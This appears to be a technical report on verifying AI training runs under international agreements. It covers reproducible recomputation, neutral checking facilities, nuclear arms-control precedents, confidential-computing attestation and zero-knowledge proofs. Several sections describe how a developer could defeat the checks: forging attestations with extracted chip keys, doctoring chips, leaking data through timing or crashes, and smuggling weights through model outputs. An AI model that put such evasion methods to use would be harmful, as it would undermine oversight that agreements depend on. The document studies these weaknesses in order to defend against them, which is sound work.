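The other exact method is to make the chips add in the same order every time. This used to slow training a lot, mainly because of the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates distant words to each other. Qiang and colleagues found that fixing the order in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, makes threads wait for one another and cuts speed by up to 37.9 percent. Fixing the order within most other operations slows training only slightly.

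Much of that slowdown disappeared in 2026. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that threads wait less, which made the fixed-order backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast and a whole block of a model about 5 percent faster on average. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting altogether by choosing a rounding scale in advance and converting each partial result to a whole number, because whole numbers give the same total in any order. On an H100, this version ran 5 percent faster than the fastest version without a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds a fixed order into a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. Of 27 programs tested on two Nvidia chips, 19 ran within 10 percent of their normal speed.

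These measurements cover single operations. The best evidence for a complete training system comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes programs for training and running its model that are deterministic from end to end, "with minimal performance overhead", though it gives no percentage for the whole system. In the backward pass of attention, for instance, each processor on the chip collects its results separately, and the chip then adds them up in a fixed order. DeepSeek made its programs deterministic mainly to find bugs and the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. Qiang and colleagues say that deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, so an inspector who asks for it may be asking for something that some developers already have.

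Higher figures have been reported for a different task, which is making a model's answers repeat exactly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this first reduced speed by about 61.5 percent, and later work brought the reduction down to about 34 percent. A chatbot processes each request together with whatever others arrive at that moment, so for its answer to repeat exactly, the answer must not depend on those other requests. In ordinary training, the transcript specifies every batch, so this problem doesn't arise.

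In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, so the developer cannot commit to that text before the run, as Shavit acknowledges, but could commit to each batch as soon as the model has written it. The facility can then repeat only the updates to confirm that the model trained on this text. It has to repeat the writing as well to confirm that the model wrote it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that engineers have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible in this sense.

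With exact results, the facility can compare two hashes instead of two sets of weights. Both sides can also trace the cause of a mismatch, which may be a faulty chip rather than a lie. In Arun and colleagues' method, two parties who disagree compare hashes to find the first update where their results differ, then the first operation in that update where they differ. A referee repeats only that operation. If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, finding that update takes less than 6 percent of the original training.

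### What the record has to say about the hardware

A fixed order on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same order on another. Arun and colleagues wrote operations that give identical results on several types of Nvidia chips, but training a language model with a billion parameters took 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on the older T4. Their version works only with 32-bit numbers and a single chip. Given these slowdowns, it makes more sense to equip the facility with the same chips the developer used.

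The transcript should therefore describe the hardware and software in detail. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a trained model gave identical results on repeated runs only when the chip model, software versions, number format and number of chips sharing each layer stayed the same. Even then, some models with compressed weights gave varying results, which the paper traces to particular conversion programs. Training needs at least as much detail, since the backward pass adds more sums.

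The number of chips is a problem because a checking facility will usually have far fewer than the developer's cluster. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves part of the problem by adding numbers in the same tree-shaped order however many chips share a layer. This covers running a model, including generating text during reinforcement learning. A training run also adds up gradients from thousands of chips, and the facility would have to add those in the original order too. If it can, having fewer chips mostly means that the check takes longer. At the speed Meta reached, 500 H100s could repeat 60 of Llama's 11,500 segments in about 12 days.

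## Running an agreed checking program in a neutral facility

Before anyone can repeat part of a training run, the developer has to load its checkpoints and training text onto a computer. The inspector can't trust results from the developer's own machines, but the developer may lose control of its model if it uses the inspector's. In a neutral facility, the two sides agree beforehand on what the computers will do and what may leave the building.

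Suppose they want to repeat 1 percent of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 115 of its 11,500 segments. The check would go like this:

1. Engineers from both sides write the checking program and read every line. The developer's engineers look for anything that could reveal a secret, and the inspector's for any way a false claim could pass.
2. Each side compiles the program (translates it into machine code) on its own computers. If both fix the compiler version and strip out details such as the date, they get exactly the same file and can compare hashes. Engineers call this a reproducible build. It exposes tampering by either side, though not a flaw in a compiler that both use.
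3. Both sides inspect the facility's machines, install the program and seal the hall.
4. The developer delivers encrypted drives and sends the decryption keys separately.
5. The program hashes the files, compares the hashes with the commitments made during the run, and repeats the segments.
6. The facility announces "pass" or "fail" and nothing else.
7. Staff wipe the machines and shred the drives while both sides watch.

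The developer's training code is also secret, so the inspector's engineers can't read it in step 1. The checking program can instead run that code in an isolated part of the system that can only output new weights for hashing.

Shredding the drives costs little. The opening checkpoints of 115 segments take up about 564 terabytes, which requires 21 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of about €500 per drive in its own storage estimate, which puts the total at roughly €10,000. The chips' main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but server boards also have small permanent memories, which staff must erase or keep in the building.

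### How big, and how soon

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of such a facility. Its scheme uses two data centres that both sides have inspected. The developer trains models in the first, which produces commitments as it runs. The second, preferably in a third country, does only the checking, and nothing enters or leaves it unless both sides agree. The second centre could check training data, code, settings, transcripts and finished models against any rule that a program can apply. It could not by itself verify work that relied on outside tools such as the internet, which matters for models that search the web during reinforcement learning.

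Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar "mutually trusted data center". It could rerun segments, as in Shavit's scheme, and also confirm the model's architecture or a reported test score. They rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to six years from November 2024. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately and produce a working system within a few years of serious effort. Both groups see security against a capable state as the main obstacle. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built.

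The machines themselves are a modest part of the problem. One percent of Llama's run is 3.8×10^23 FLOP. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta's chips reached, it takes 264,000 chip-hours:

| Time allowed | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| One week | 1,570 |
| 30 days | 370 |
| 90 days | 120 |

The 30-day version would draw less than half a megawatt. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of servers and cables, the hardware would cost about $15 million, a little over 2 percent of the cost of Meta's 16,384 chips at the same price. Guards, inspections and a specially built hall could easily cost more than the hardware. An inspector who picks 115 segments at random has a 99.7 percent chance of finding a false one if 5 percent are false, and a 69 percent chance if 1 percent are.

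With far fewer than 120 chips, memory becomes the limit, because the weights and optimizer state alone fill 62 H100s. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that could reduce this memory requirement. The system divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers and commits to the values passing between them, so a checker can repeat a single block without holding the whole model in memory. For a model like Llama 405B, the values at one boundary would take up about 520 gigabytes in one forward pass of a 16-million-token batch, so it would make sense to record them only when the developer reruns a segment that the inspector has picked.

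### The precedent from nuclear arms control

Arms controllers have faced much the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the owner has to hide the warhead's design. An ordinary radiation detector reveals too much, because the gamma-ray energies show which isotopes are inside and in what proportions. Engineers therefore put the detector and a small computer inside a shielded box, called an information barrier, that shows only a green or red light.

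The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem for nuclear material from 1996 to 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative. Their equipment was meant to test whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Specialists demonstrated the method and lawyers drafted a model agreement, but the two countries never placed any material under the agreement.

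In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, engineers from a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons jointly designed and built an information barrier. They rehearsed inspections using a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. The project showed that a country without warheads can help build the device that checks them, but each side still found it hard to be sure that the other hadn't altered the device while alone with it. A common remedy is to build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The copy used near the warhead has to stay behind because it may have recorded information about the warhead.

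*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to check a warhead without measuring its secret design. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a bank of detectors. The owner has secretly preloaded each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total, producing a flat, uninformative image. To stop the owner from loading counts that suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which detectors go behind the tested item and which behind a reference warhead. The method worked in simulations, and a later experiment used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes. The method requires a reference warhead that everyone accepts as real, and an item that doesn't match it leaves a pattern in the image, which may reveal part of the design.

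States have not yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads under a treaty, but simpler instruments have succeeded. Harack and colleagues attribute the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 partly to a device that let American inspectors confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant were permitted. Work on the device began years before the treaty was signed.

Checking an AI training run differs from inspecting a warhead in several ways. An information barrier for warheads can use slow, simple electronics that specialists can take apart and understand, while repeating a training segment requires hundreds of extremely complex chips. A leak can also reveal more in the AI case, because a drive that leaves the facility with the weights on it contains the whole model, while a leaking detector reveals only facts about a warhead. AI is easier in one respect, since a hash identifies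 a file exactly and the inspector doesn't need a trusted reference copy.

### Whose chips

Exact reruns need the same type of chip the developer used, so a Chinese inspector checking an American run would probably have to rely on Nvidia's chips, and an American inspector checking a Chinese run might have to rely on Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides need confidence in every company along the supply chain, from the chip's designer to the maker of its memory. They think building that confidence could take years of joint work, though several layers of ordinary security may be enough.

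Inspecting finished chips isn't enough to verify them. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. Chip makers are also unlikely to let a rival state watch production.

The two sides could buy more chips than they need and destroy a random sample to check for tampering. Neither side should choose the sample alone. Each can commit to a secret number and reveal it once both have committed, and the two numbers combined then determine which chips are sampled. Cankaya and colleagues use this procedure for another purpose. If the two sides bought 430 chips and destroyed 60, the sample would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one doctored chip with 22 doctored chips among the 430, and a 14 percent chance with only one. Inspectors would also have to recognise a doctored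 chip, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether stripping a chip layer by layer would reveal its whole design.

A better approach is to use the fast chips only to repeat the training, and have a separate, much simpler device hash the result and compare it with the commitment. The two sides could make that device together in an older factory, or use chips with a single layer of circuitry, which inspectors can image reliably. Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, because a saboteur at the factory can't know what the circuit will be. By their figures, a $4,000 FPGA could hash 410 gigabits per second using about an eighth of its capacity, which is fast enough to hash a 4.9-terabyte checkpoint in about a minute and a half.

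With this arrangement, a doctored AI chip that miscalculates will nearly always make the check fail, because the resulting weights won't match the committed hash. Producing a false pass takes more planning. For example, if the real run used forbidden documents, the developer could hide them among the loaded files and doctor the chips to train on them instead of the declared ones.

### What else could leave the building

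A one-word verdict can carry more than one bit through its timing. If a check takes about 30 days and the program can finish at any second, a hidden instruction could encode 21 bits in the choice of second. The facility should therefore announce every result at an hour fixed in advance. Crashes can also leak information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre serving customers could send up to 13 bits with each faked hardware failure by choosing where to cut off an answer. If a check crashes, the checking facility should report only "no result", at the same fixed hour.

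Computers also give off radio waves, heat and sound, and their power use varies with their work. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip encrypts its memory. The inspector could see total power use over longer periods, which doesn't carry the same risk.

Cutting every cable creates a problem because the cameras and sensors that reassure the two sides have to send their signals somewhere. A camera can also leak information. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using an optical splitter on cables that carry data to the inspector. The splitter is a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, so the developer receives a copy of everything the inspector receives without having to trust a processor to report it. They still think that trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile.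 The remaining leakage matters most for small secrets, such as a single design choice.

Staff may remember confidential information even after the facility's machines have been wiped. Scher and Thiergart suggest having staff live on site with limited outside contact. This measure requires more political will than engineering, and it could partly make up for weak chip security while better chips are being developed.

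### How far a proof of the program helps

Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has some property, can replace part of the line-by-line reading. The useful property here is noninterference, which means that the program produces identical output, with the same length and timing, for any two sets of secret files that should get the same verdict. The output therefore can't reveal anything about the files beyond the verdict. A computer can check every step of such a proof.

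Proving a program correct is realistic for the small program that compares hashes, adds up tokens and reports the result. It is much harder for a developer's training code, with all the libraries and chip drivers beneath it, so there is good reason to keep that code isolated and prove only that nothing gets out except weights for hashing. A proof also assumes that the chips carry out instructions correctly, and it doesn't help if the claim being checked is badly worded.

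### Tying the loaded files to the real run

A developer that also trained an undeclared model could still pass the check with genuine files from the declared one, so the inspector needs evidence from the machines used for training. That evidence could come from Shavit's snapshots or from chips that attest to the code they run.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a third approach, which works with existing chips. They would put a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash the data passing through and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to bring the underlying data to the facility. The facility then repeats the work and checks whether the result has the same hash. The device would also hash any weights that leave the data centre openly, so the inspector could look for the declared model among the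 hashes and ask about any other large file.

The device is designed for data centres that answer customers' requests. Its designers have not yet tested it, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device can't detect a secret run whose results never leave the building. A developer can also hide results in a model's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token, if reruns of those answers allow for small numerical differences. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of this channel, which is another reason to ask developers for deterministic software.

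### When the answer is "fail"

A fail may mean that the developer cheated, but it may also mean that a chip miscalculated, a file was missing or the checking program had a bug. An output of only "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish between these causes.

False alarms could be common. Chips occasionally return a wrong number without an error message, and the Llama Team traced six of its interruptions to such silent errors. If six more had gone undetected in different segments of the committed record, a check of 1 percent of the run would include at least one about 6 percent of the time. An honest developer would then fail, because correct chips can't reproduce the error. Suppose one developer in 20 cheats and the check catches 95 percent of the cheats. With a 6 percent false-alarm rate, fewer than half of all failed checks would be real violations.

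The two sides therefore need an appeals procedure before the first check, since after a fail each will want the rules that favour it. It could release information in stages, stopping as soon as the dispute is settled:

| Stage | What happens | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The facility repeats the failed segments on other machines | Whether the fail stands |
| 2 | The program reports one of a few agreed causes | For example, that the files didn't match the commitments |
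| 3 | The program finds the first operation that differs and repeats it | Whether one wrong calculation explains the mismatch |
| 4 | A human assessor examines the disputed material | A yes or no to each agreed question |
| 5 | The developer opens a disputed batch or setting | The contents of that item |

Stage 2 is useful because the two basic failures suggest different causes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* separates them by checking first that the stored records are intact and then that the training reproduces. Records that don't match their hashes suggest a damaged drive or substituted files, while intact records that don't reproduce suggest a hardware error or a false transcript. Stage 3 can use Arun and colleagues' method. The developer should never have to reveal a whole checkpoint, since that would reveal the model.

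Harack and colleagues proposed the human assessor in stage 4. Both sides agree on what the assessor may see, and the assessor sends out one bit per judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest that the signal could be as crude as a flag visible from far outside the building. An assessor can judge a short training plan or a strange piece of code, but hardly 60 terabytes of text. Because the assessor will remember what they saw, precautions are needed afterwards. Mild ones include a ban of some years on working for any government or leading AI company. In the extreme case, the assessor would live in an isolated place for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable unless the survival of an important agreement is at stake. Microsoft and Huawei already accept a milder form of such inspection by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

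Each extra answer reveals a little more about the developer's secrets, and sometimes about the inspector's tests, so the procedure should limit the number of rounds. It also has to deal with stalling by either side. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a newly trained model leaves the developer's data centre encrypted with two keys, one from each side, and the developer can't use the model until the inspector releases the second key. This gives the developer a strong reason to resolve a failed check quickly, but it also lets an inspector delay a rival's product because of a false alarm, so the inspector needs a deadline too. Baker and colleagues compare a developer's refusal to continue with cases in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation, so that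 nobody would have to prove what was in the files.

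## Using chips that attest to the code they run

Building a neutral facility may take years, and the developer has to bring its checkpoints and training text there. The checking program could instead run in the developer's own data centre, on chips that keep the developer from interfering with it. Many server chips can already set up an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read, and sign an attestation, a statement of which code is running inside it. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that customers usually use it to rent a machine without letting the cloud company see what it computes, and the chip confirms that the machine ran their code. An inspector needs the same confirmation about a machine that belongs to the developer.

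### From power-on to a signed statement

The process begins when the server starts. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can't overwrite this register, only extend it:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

Measured boot records the start-up firmware in a register first, then the program that loads the operating system, then the operating system, and finally the checking program. Changing any of them, or their order, changes the register's final value. Altered software can still load, but the register will then hold a value that the inspector doesn't recognise.

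Each chip also has a built-in secret key that software can't read, and the chip maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the inspector asks for an attestation, the chip signs the register's value with the secret key. The certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip, so the inspector doesn't have to visit the data centre.

While the program runs, the processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to the server's memory, so someone who controls the operating system or opens the case should see only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia hardware also encrypts data sent between the processor and the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the training) and between GPUs in the same server.

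The developer's files arrive encrypted, and only approved code gets the key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this process in a system from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. The enclave requests a single-use random number from a key server. The chip then produces an attestation covering that number, the hash of the running software and a new public key. The key server checks the signature and the certificates, including whether anyone has revoked them. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it; otherwise, it sends no key. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, although its public demonstration uses made-up attestations.

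### Following a FLOP count to the inspector

Suppose a developer claims that a run used at most 10^25 FLOP. The two sides write a counting program together, as they would for a neutral facility, and each works out the register value that a server should have after loading it. The inspector sends a random number and checks the first attestation against the expected value. The counting program then loads the developer's secret training code into an isolated area, hands it the batches, keeps count and hashes the final weights. At the end, the chip signs a second attestation with contents like these:

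```
software:     register value for the agreed counting program
challenge:    the inspector's random number
result:       total ≤ 10^25, transcript root R, weights hash W
signature:    made with the chip's built-in key
certificate:  the chip maker's signature for that key
```

The inspector can check this on a laptop in well under a second. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the two hashes tie the count to the declared run and model. The inspector learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

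The attestation shows which program ran, but not whether that program counts correctly. If the program counts tokens, the developer's code could train several times on each batch and report it once. The program could instead record how long it had each GPU and assume that the GPU ran at peak speed throughout. This gives an upper bound, but it overstates the compute used. An H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format, while Meta's chips reached 400 trillion, so Llama's 3.8×10^25 FLOP would count as about 9.5×10^25. That is acceptable for a developer far below the cap, but one close to it would need a program that counts the operations sent to the GPU, which gives both sides more code to read.

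### Systems that do part of this already

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system for testing a secret model with a secret test. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area and releases a single score. It also publishes an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, so a user can later confirm that a service runs the model that got this score.

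Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model with 8 billion weights in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the difference came from not having a GPU. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to save memory, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59 to 51 percent.

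OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, works on the same problem. At the May 2026 workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented a set-up in which auditors test a model without seeing it or showing the developer their tests, which may contain classified material. Schnabl and colleagues criticise an OpenMined system from 2023 as too specialised and hard to reproduce.

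Other tools attest to training itself. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, which uses the security chip found on most server motherboards to measure the software at start-up and then bind the hash of the finished weights to the training code, the data and the amount of computing used. AICert checks the same claim as recomputation without repeating any training. But it was only a proof of concept for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and nobody outside the project had audited it.

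### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most useful figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they ran each job with and without protection on the same server, with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
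| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations inside a GPU run at full speed, so the slowdown comes from communication. With the standard software, the GPU stopped after every token and waited for an encrypted transfer to the CPU. The adapted software makes that transfer in the background. In training, all of the slowdown came from encrypting the results that GPUs constantly exchange. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had identified the same bottleneck by emulating encrypted links.

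Protection slows some jobs more. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 that switched repeatedly between several models. It did 45 to 70 percent more work without protection, mainly because protection required encrypting and decrypting a whole model at every switch. This overhead matters little in training, because the weights stay on the GPUs.

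If a run like Llama's also lost 10 to 13 percent of its throughput, training would take 74 to 77 days instead of 67. Many developers might accept that, since it is a smaller slowdown than training at higher precision so that others can repeat the run exactly.

### Why the largest runs don't fit yet

Asad and Grunseid measured only one server, and Llama needed about 2,000, so nobody knows whether the 13 percent figure would hold at that scale. Traffic between servers is harder to protect. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, so each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights. After each batch, a GPU had to exchange roughly 19 gigabytes with GPUs in other servers, counting four bytes per weight for the gradients and two for the updated weights. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted link between a GPU and the processor carried at most about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with more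 than 50 without encryption. If all the traffic had to take that route, the exchange would take two seconds instead of 0.4, and a complete update in Meta's run took only about five seconds. GPUs can do some of the exchange while they calculate, so the slowdown would be smaller than these times suggest, but it could easily exceed 13 percent.

Size is a problem even for running a finished model. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, and *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions frontier models with weights of several terabytes. Developers would also lose some of the tools they use to find out why a large run is slow, because Nvidia restricts detailed timing and profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks. After a crash, each replacement server has to start, attest and receive its keys before it can join the run.

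Enclaves are practical today for fine-tuning, and for testing models that fit in one server. They could also help with recomputation, which needs far fewer chips.

### The developer holds the machine

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent machines from a cloud company, which has little to gain from breaking into the enclave and would risk its reputation by trying. When a training run is being verified, the machine belongs to the party with the strongest motive to cheat. If that party is a government, it could give its engineers a good laboratory and years to break in.

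The inspector also has to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates. If the chip maker certified a key that isn't in any chip, whoever held that key could sign false attestations that pass every check. A government could order a company to do this. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so China would have reason to doubt their chips' attestations about an American run. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on any chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors. A false result would then go undetected only if every enclave produced it, but each added vendor is another whose failure could leak the model or the test.

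Attestation also doesn't show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of connecting to an enclave. An attacker could let the user verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to another machine. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A FLOP count would still be valid, because the signature covers the result itself, but the inspector might send a secret test to a machine that the developer can read.

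### Attacks since 2025

Researchers have repeatedly broken the main server enclaves, whose current versions are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on one of these two to protect the CPU side.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee broken |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, older memory type | Secrecy of memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, older memory type | Integrity of memory |
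| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, current memory type | Secrecy, including attestation keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Physical, current memory type | Integrity of memory, and attestation on Intel TDX |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of an AMD server's software | Secrecy of memory |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of an AMD server's software and start-up firmware, plus a plug-in card | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |

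An attack that only reads memory can still undermine verification. The developer already knows its own weights and data, but the memory can also contain the inspector's test or the key that signs attestations. TEE.fail obtained such keys. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use them to get around Nvidia's protection as well and run AI jobs without an enclave. A developer could run an undeclared training program this way and still send the inspector a valid attestation. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

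Researchers used the DDRop attack to produce a false attestation on a fully updated Intel system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). They altered the stored record of which software had started, so a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one. The equipment cost less than $200, and they needed only brief access to the server.

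In its *TEE.fail* notice (2025), Intel says it considers such physical attacks out of scope, as it did for WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD also says, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it doesn't plan to provide mitigations. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers expect real attackers to include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and police. An AI developer that owns its data centre has better physical access to the chips than any of these.

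AMD releases fixes for attacks that its design was meant to withstand. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. It planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. An inspector can insist on the updated version because the attestation includes the firmware. But a developer who knew of a flaw before it was repaired could have forged attestations, and Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD also treats some leaks that need no physical access as out of scope. Its *TDXRay* notice puts techniques that trace which parts of memory a program uses in that category.

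### Seals and enclosures

Chip makers leave physical attacks to others, so someone else has to protect the server. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if anyone opens it, and a stronger version erases the keys. Baker and colleagues list suitable enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. Some protection may move into the chips. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the silicon against attacks through the back of the chip, apparently for its configurable Versal chips rather than its GPUs.

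How strong the enclosures must be depends on which certificates the inspector accepts. If the inspector accepts any genuine certificate, the developer can buy one server, extract its key in a laboratory and sign a false total for the entire run. The inspector can prevent this by registering every chip beforehand and requiring each server to attest to its own share of the count. With 2,000 servers, a developer who extracts one key can then hide only about 0.05 percent of the work. To hide half the run, the developer would have to tamper with half the servers. If tampering leaves a visible trace, an inspector who examined ten servers at random would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

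This doesn't keep a test secret, because the developer can read the test by compromising a single server. Enclaves in the developer's building are better suited to counting than to hidden tests, which should run on machines that the developer can't open.

### Open designs and chips built by rivals

Better chips would need less protection from the enclosures. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial designs are a weak basis for a treaty, because chip makers rush to release products and customers can't judge how secure those products are. They prefer open designs that experts from all sides can examine, and point to projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Open designs can still contain subtle weaknesses. For example, people have long suspected the US National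 Security Agency of weakening two published encryption standards.

Their main proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a separate security processor in a protective enclosure. The processor produces verifiable statements about what the AI chip has done and can also limit what it will do. It is flexible because the parties can change the rules later. If two blocs don't trust each other, each could build its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The mechanism that compares the two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps two nested boxes, one made by each bloc.

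Aarne and Petrie think that states could build on existing technology to expand a basic version relatively quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around checks built into chips until research makes substantial progress, and warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. They think some external devices could be added to existing chips, which would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes attestation from inside a powerful rival state's data centre as insufficient on its own, and recommends outside measurements, such as power use, as a second source of evidence.

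Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose installing cameras, posting staff from each bloc and closely examining about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but they would have only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single doctored device. Aarne and Petrie therefore also propose assigning devices to buyers at random, so that nobody could send a doctored one to a particular data centre.

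## Proving training steps with zero-knowledge proofs

A developer who extracts one chip's key can sign false attestations, and even if the key is safe, the inspector has to trust the company that issued it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems because the inspector can check it with arithmetic, without trusting the machine that produced it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) defined what such a proof should achieve for model training, and noted that general-purpose proof systems could in theory handle any model but would take far too long. The practical methods of that time handled logistic regression, which has one weight per input and a single output. Newer systems can prove fine-tuning steps on models with 13 billion weights.

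### From a program to equations

These proofs do arithmetic with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9, and 100 acts as −1. Mathematicians call this number system a finite field. Many proof systems use a p with about 77 digits.

The developer turns the program into equations between such numbers. For a program that calculates y = (a + b) × c, the equations are s = a + b and y = s × c. The developer commits to the secret inputs and to intermediate values such as s. In a training update, the intermediate values include the outputs of every layer and all the gradients.

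Showing the inspector every equation would reveal the secrets, so the proof combines them into one. Move everything in each equation to one side, so that it should equal zero, and call the results e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The inspector picks a random number r, and the developer proves that

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … = 0

If every equation holds, this is true for any r. If one fails, the left side is a polynomial in r with at least one nonzero coefficient, and such a polynomial of degree d equals zero for at most d values of r. With a trillion equations and a 77-digit p, the probability that a false claim passes this test is below 10^−64. A proof of the whole run would expose even a single wrong multiplication, which spot checks by recomputation could miss.

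### Checking one matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, with p = 101:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The method is called sumcheck, and it relies on folding, which replaces two numbers with one. Folding a pair at a point t gives (1 − t) times the first number plus t times the second.

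1. The inspector picks two random points, here 2 and 3. Folding the rows of A at 2 gives (5, 6), and folding the columns of B at 3 gives (8, 10). Folding C both ways gives 100.
2. If C is correct, then 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must equal 100, which it does. One equation has replaced four.
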